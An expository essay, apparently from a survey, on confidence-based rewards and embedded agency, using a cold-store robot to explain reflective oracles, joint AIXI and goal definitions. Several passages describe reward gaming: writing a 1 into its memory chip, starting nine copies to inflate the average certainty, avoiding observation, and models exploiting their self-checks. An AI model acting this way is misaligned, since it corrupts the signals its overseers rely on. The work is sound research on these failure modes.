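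*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) keeps a reward on the model's probabilities but ties it to a known correct answer. The model gathers information over many turns. After each turn, a program reads off b, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and pays

reward for turn t = log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

Suppose b goes from 0.05 to 0.10, then to 0.40, and then back to 0.20. In bits, the rewards are 1, 2 and −1. They sum to log₂(0.20 / 0.05) = 2, so the total depends only on where b starts and ends. The model cannot earn extra by losing the answer and finding it again. If it becomes certain of a wrong answer, b falls and it loses reward, whereas it would have gained reward for self-certainty. This is the logarithmic accuracy score from the cold store example, given in steps as b changes.

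*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) rewards actions according to a belief computed by a simulator rather than the agent's own belief. The simulator determines exactly which answers are still consistent with the evidence. In one example, answering before the evidence is sufficient scores −7.42, while taking one more step than necessary reduces the reward only by a small time discount. A separate term scores the agent's stated belief, which is a list of possible answers that the method treats as equally probable. If the right answer is one of four on the list, the score is log₂(1/4), or −2 bits. Leaving out the right answer incurs a fixed penalty.

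Both methods need a known answer or a simulator that can calculate what the evidence supports, and the confidence rewards were meant to remove that need. A survey by He and colleagues describes sources that are easier to obtain. Ordinary text can supply the answer, because the next word is already there. One method in the survey has the model reason before predicting the next word and rewards it for how much the reasoning improves the prediction.

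Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve. He et al. trained models to combine given numbers into a target value and rewarded solutions that the models judged correct in a separate check. These models solved more problems than models trained with an entropy reward. The checks became less accurate around step 200, which He et al. attribute to the models exploiting them, but then recovered. The models were still judging their own work, but whether a judgement was right depended on arithmetic, not on the models' confidence.

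## When the agent is part of the world it models

A language model's confidence is a set of numbers on a computer, and the robot's belief that the store is cold is a pattern of charge in a memory chip, which is in the cold store with the food. Most of the definitions so far ignore this and treat the belief as part of the agent but not part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and compare them to Alexei, who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons but isn't in the game himself. Every real robot is like the paper's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same kind of parts.

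### Which physical state is the belief?

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded automaton, whose inputs, outputs and internal states are all part of the environment's state. Its capacity cannot exceed its finite number of internal states. If the robot's chip has 8 bits for the belief, the robot has 256 possible beliefs. The chip can store a belief of 0.7 as 179 out of 255, or about 0.702, and a belief of 1 as 255.

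A goal about the belief is now a goal about the chip. Let e be the state of everything in the store, and let r(e) be the belief that the designer reads off from e. The goal of certainty becomes

U(e) = −H(r(e))

which is an environment-based goal. It differs from the goal of a cold store only in the part of e that it scores. The designer has to choose r, and the choice is hardest when the robot can copy or rebuild itself:

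| What counts as the robot's belief | After the robot moves to a new chip | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| The number at a fixed place on the old chip | The old chip still counts, though the robot no longer uses it | Leave a 1 on the old chip |
| The number that the policy reads before it acts | The new chip counts | Write a 1 on the new chip |
| The average over all running copies of the robot | Both chips count if both copies run | Start nine copies that hold a 1 |

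Under the last definition, the nine copies cut the average uncertainty from 0.881 to 0.088 bits, but the original robot is as uncertain as before. The middle definition comes closest to what people mean by a belief, because it picks out the number that guides action. Like the belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues, it still has to track changes in how the robot represents its beliefs.

Hibbard suggests protecting a large, exposed memory with a small, secure one. The secure memory holds the keys for authentication codes, which reveal whether anything has altered the large memory. This protects the belief from an intruder, but not from the robot if the robot can use the keys.

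More generally, the designer must say which part of a world is the agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, works with simple artificial worlds such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. A program can find the gliders at each step and match them to those at the next. But when two gliders collide and a glider comes out, this method can't determine which one survived.

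Biehl avoids the matching by evaluating whole patterns across space and time. He counts a pattern as an entity if every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms fit this definition, since half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also fit, so the measure identifies things in general. Biehl leaves the definition of goals to others. For large systems, the calculation requires heavy approximation. A robot's designer has an easier task because she knows where the memory was at the start. She faces the gliders' problem again, however, if the robot merges two memories into one.

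The robot needs to solve the same problem from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal in which an agent separates three things: what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. For the robot, the bridging hypothesis might be that the number it plans with is the charge in a certain chip. The robot needs this hypothesis to avoid ruining the chip while moving shelves, but it can also use it to work out where to write a 1.

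An agent made of parts faces another danger. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one subsystem that aims at accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. The second may try to fool the first if it becomes much more capable. They admit that real agents do not divide so neatly.

### A model that contains its owner

To pursue a goal about its future beliefs, a robot has to predict them. They depend on what the robot will do and how it will update its beliefs, so its model of the world must include a model of the robot, and the robot being modeled uses that same world model.

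The included model cannot be complete because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. A tiny world made up of the 8-bit chip and one more bit for the temperature has 512 possible states, but the chip can distinguish only 256. The limit applies to states, not rules, since a program can contain its own source code through a technique called quining. A robot could therefore know exactly how it works and still be unable to track everything that happens in it.

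Besides size, another obstacle arises if the robot predicts whether it will run the cooler and then does the opposite. Running the cooler would raise its belief in "cold" to 0.99, and leaving it off would keep the belief at 0.7.

| Prediction | What the robot does | Predicted later belief | Actual later belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will run the cooler | leaves it off | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| It will leave the cooler off | runs it | 0.7 | 0.99 |

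More memory or time would not help, because any prediction the robot reaches triggers the action that refutes it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will read the map and build to prove it wrong. They also suggest a similar rule as a good way to make an agent explore: if it becomes too sure of its next action, it takes a different one.

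The robot can avoid this problem by predicting a probability. Suppose it runs the cooler if its predicted chance of doing so is below 0.5, leaves it off if the chance is above 0.5, and tosses a fair coin at exactly 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 is then a fixed point, and with it the robot correctly expects its later belief to average 0.845.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano turned this escape into a general method in 2015 by introducing reflective oracles. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult it, such as whether a machine's chance of a given output is greater than some number q. It must answer correctly if the chance is above or below q, but may answer at random if the chance is exactly q.

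Suppose the robot asks the oracle whether its own chance of running the cooler is greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the chance is 0, and if it always answers no, the chance is 1, so both answers are wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the chance is exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Demski and Garrabrant value this solution because it treats agents like any other part of the world, but it assumes that agents have unlimited processing power.

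### Knowing one's own action

Even a correct self-prediction can get in the way of a decision. If the robot's self-model gives probability 1 to leaving the cooler off, the robot cannot work out how likely the store is to be cold if it runs the cooler. The usual formula gives

P(cold and run) / P(run) = 0/0

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse than get stuck. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, a program may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill pays more, it takes that bill, and otherwise it takes the $10 bill. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5:

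1. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
2. If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself.
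5. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P.
6. So the program finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The robot could likewise avoid looking because it accepts the sentence "if I read the thermometer, I will end up less certain," which would be true only because the robot never looks.

Random exploration helps because an agent that sometimes takes the other bill sees what happens. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. They imagine a security guard whose employer can read his source code. The guard might get away with one random theft, but the employer would never hire him if the code showed that he steals as a matter of policy.

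The same difficulty extends over time, because an embedded agent's future self is also part of its environment. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied agents that treat their future versions this way. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that simple approaches in a model based on formal logic fail in one of two ways. Some let the agent put off an important task forever. For example, a robot that has to read its thermometer once could conclude each day that tomorrow's version will do it, and never read it. Others prevent the agent from justifying even an obviously safe change to its own code.

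### A history of agents

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. The first extends their model of mortality by putting the agent's memory, as well as its code, inside the environment. At each step the agent computes a candidate for its next version, and the environment returns the actual next version, which may be different. In the second, the environment runs the agent in place of an outside computer, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment gives it.

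Separate actions and observations are then unnecessary, because the environment can write a reading directly into the agent. What remains is a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, with the value

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every agent πₜ that could come next. ρ is the probability that the environment produces that agent after the history so far, u is the utility of the history, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula maximizes only over the first program, π₁, and not over actions. The length of π₁ has to be limited because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

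Suppose u looks only at the robot's memory. At each of two steps, with a weight of 0.5 each, it gives a score of 1 if the memory holds a belief in "cold" of at least 0.95. Damp wipes the memory for good with probability 0.1 per step. A program that starts by writing a 1 has the value

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.855

A program that instead takes one reading passes the threshold with probability 0.66, so its value is 0.66 × 0.855, or about 0.564. The designer who maximizes V installs the program that writes a 1.

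Orseau and Ring note that after the first step, πₜ need not be the agent in any ordinary sense. It can be a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function uses. The goal is about belief if the window covers only the memory chip, but it can be about food if the window covers the whole store. In one of their examples, a survival agent in a world like the Game of Life scores 1 while a pattern they call its "heart" stays intact. The heart may drift from the cells where it began, and the line between agent and environment may disappear.

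The framework also avoids self-reference. Orseau and Ring define the value of each possible first program, π₁, by what the environment would go on to compute, and pick the program with the highest value. That program reasons about itself as much as is useful, and perhaps not at all. Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes a kind of superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside, which no embedded agent can do. Orseau and Ring also note that real programmers are part of the environment, so even the choice of π₁ results from the environment's initial conditions.

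Hibbard calls the framework elegant and thinks it can express any way of embedding an agent, because it assumes so little. But he finds that having so few assumptions also leaves the main problem unsolved, because the framework includes no method for calculating ρ. AIXI and its relatives estimate such probabilities from observations, but Orseau and Ring make no assumptions about observations. They concede that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

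Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns a model of itself along with its model of the environment. It calculates how well earlier stretches of its history turned out and learns to predict such values, so that it can judge actions that would damage it or give it more computing power. He sees no circularity in this, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models. This addresses the worry about size but not the problem of the robot that does the opposite of its prediction, since an approximate prediction can be refuted as easily as an exact one.

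Hibbard also uses randomness in that case. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the opponent can predict the agent's choices and the agent's model is accurate, the agent will find that every choice loses. It may infer from this that something is predicting it. If it chooses at random with equal probabilities, it wins half the time, so Hibbard gives his agent a special action that means "choose at random".

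### AIXI as part of its own sequence

AIXI assumes that some program produces its percepts, but it treats its actions as coming from outside that program. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. Its predictor assumes that a single unknown program produces the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI then plans in the usual way, using the predictor's forecasts of the next percept after each possible action.

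No program can calculate the choices of an ideal planner like AIXI. The predictor considers only what programs can produce, so the true sequence of actions is not among its hypotheses. Since nothing useful is known about that sequence, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case and allow any actions.

They test the predictor on a very simple world in which every percept copies the action before it, as if a thermometer showed "cold" exactly when the robot pressed a button. Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that some sequence of actions prevents the joint predictor from ever settling on the right predictions. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls towards 0.

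Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem. If its prior for the copying world is 1 in 1,000, the probability it assigns to the correct run never falls below 1 in 1,000, so its total surprise is at most about 10 bits, however long the run. The joint predictor has no limit on its total surprise, because it also has to explain its own actions.

Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 restores part of the guarantee. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled joint predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions are. They think this result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

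The negative result concerns only prediction. No program can compute the troublesome action sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so it may still act well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, because its hypotheses include its own behaviour. This version still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

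### Learning about the world from one's own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also give the agent a single model of its actions and percepts. They call each hypothesis a universe because it covers both the agent and its environment. The mixture of all these hypotheses, ρ, contains a self-model that predicts the agent's next action and an environment model that predicts the percept after that action. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its weights for the universes twice each turn, once for its own action and once for the percept.

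Suppose the robot doesn't know which of two builders installed it, and thinks each equally likely. One builder works in warm stores and favours programs that often run the cooler:

| Builder | Chance that the store was warm at nine o'clock | Chance that the robot runs the cooler at ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Before it acts, the robot gives probability 0.5 to the store having been warm at nine. If it finds itself running the cooler, its probability for builder A rises to 0.75 and its probability that the store was warm rises to 0.65. If it leaves the cooler off, these probabilities fall to 0.125 and 0.275. The action at ten has no effect on the temperature at nine, but the action and the temperature both depend on the builder. An agent that updates only on percepts would stay at 0.5.

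Meulemans and colleagues focus mainly on links between agents. Two AI systems built from the same base model are likely to behave alike, so each can learn about the other from its own choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

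This kind of reasoning reopens a gap for goals about information. A robot rewarded for certainty about the temperature at nine o'clock will leave the cooler off without looking at anything, because these forecasts give 0.849 bits of uncertainty about that temperature with the cooler off and 0.934 bits with it on. The reward was supposed to give the robot no reason to do anything but look.

I don't think the robot learns anything this way. If it always picks the action that leaves it more certain, it leaves the cooler off regardless of who built it, so the action is no evidence about the builder. The apparent gain comes from the robot's self-model being wrong about how it makes this choice, and would disappear if the self-model were accurate.

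Two conditions, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, determine whether such an agent's policy makes sense and whether its self-model becomes accurate. A grain of uncertainty means that ρ gives every possible history a probability above zero. Without it, the agent runs into the same 0/0 as the robot that is sure to leave the cooler off, and its best policy is undefined. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

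But a well-defined forecast can still be bad. Suppose the robot gives weight 0.999 to a universe in which it never runs the cooler, and 0.001 to the random universe. When it considers running the cooler, all the weight moves to the random universe, where a "cold" reading has probability 0.5. If it leaves the cooler off, that probability is about 0.66. A robot that wants "cold" readings therefore leaves a working cooler off and never discovers its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an agent that is almost sure to turn left. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it associates turning right with disaster.

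A grain of truth means that, for some constant C above zero,

ρ(history) ≥ C × υ(history)

for every history, where υ is the true universe. The agent's predictions of its percepts and of its own actions then converge to the truth with probability 1. This covers the course of events that the agent actually brings about, so it does not correct the robot's forecast for a cooler that it never runs.

Meeting this condition is difficult because the true universe contains the agent. Adding a hypothesis to the agent's list changes its beliefs and may change its best policy, which would change the true universe. Adding that new universe to the list can change the policy again. The list therefore has to be a fixed point, already rich enough to contain agents that reason with it. Meulemans and colleagues obtain one such list from reflective oracles and another from a new construction, the Reflective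 Universal Inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. Both solutions meet the condition, which joint AIXI does not, but they describe idealized agents.

Meulemans and colleagues write that under these conditions, the agents act as if their actions determined which universe they live in. Each action rules out the universes in which the agent would have done something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones.

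### Goals as predictions about oneself

If acting well means making a favourable universe probable, a goal might just be a kind of prediction. Ngo's 2026 essay *On Goal-Models* suggests replacing utility functions with goal-models, which are the same type of thing as world-models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't know what a world-model is.

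A related proposal from the same year has no separate goal-model. It defines an agent's goals as the events in its self-model that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. An event g is a goal when P(g) is high and P(g | the agent does not act) is low.

This looks circular, because the agent acts on the goal, and the event counts as a goal only because the agent will act. The cold store shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the store is warm and x is the robot's probability that it will run the cooler. Running the cooler makes the store cold by evening with probability 0.99, and otherwise the store stays warm, so the robot's probability for a cold store is 0.99x. Suppose also that the robot runs the cooler if this probability is above 0.5, which makes a cold store its goal.

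If x is 1, the figure is 0.99, the robot has the goal, and it runs the cooler as predicted. If x is 0, the figure is 0, the robot lacks the goal, and it leaves the cooler off as predicted. Both self-models are correct, so the definition is consistent, and someone who could read a finished robot's self-model could use the definition to find the robot's goals. But the definition cannot explain why the robot has one goal and not another. Something else, such as a programmer, training or habit, has to select between the two self-models, just as the dark-room reply needed a fixed model to supply the animal's preferences.

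The definition also includes some side effects and excludes some goals. The cooler uses electricity, so a higher reading on the meter is likely only because the robot acts, but the robot isn't trying to raise it. Powers's method of disturbing a quantity could distinguish the goal from the side effect, because the robot would resist a rise in temperature and ignore a change in the meter. A robot with a feeble cooler may run it all day for a one-in-ten chance of a cold store. The cold store is its goal, although the event is never probable under its self-model. Requiring only that the action raise the probability would include this case, but it would also include even more side effects.

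Goals about the agent itself fit the definition most easily, but they also show its main weakness. *On Goal-Models* describes how people keep their identities true by choosing the goals and plans that fit them best and by avoiding evidence that might disprove them. A robot could hold the prediction "tonight I will be certain whether the store is cold" in the same way. Reading the thermometer, running the cooler, or writing a 1 into the chip would each make this come true, and the definition treats all three as pursuit of the same goal.
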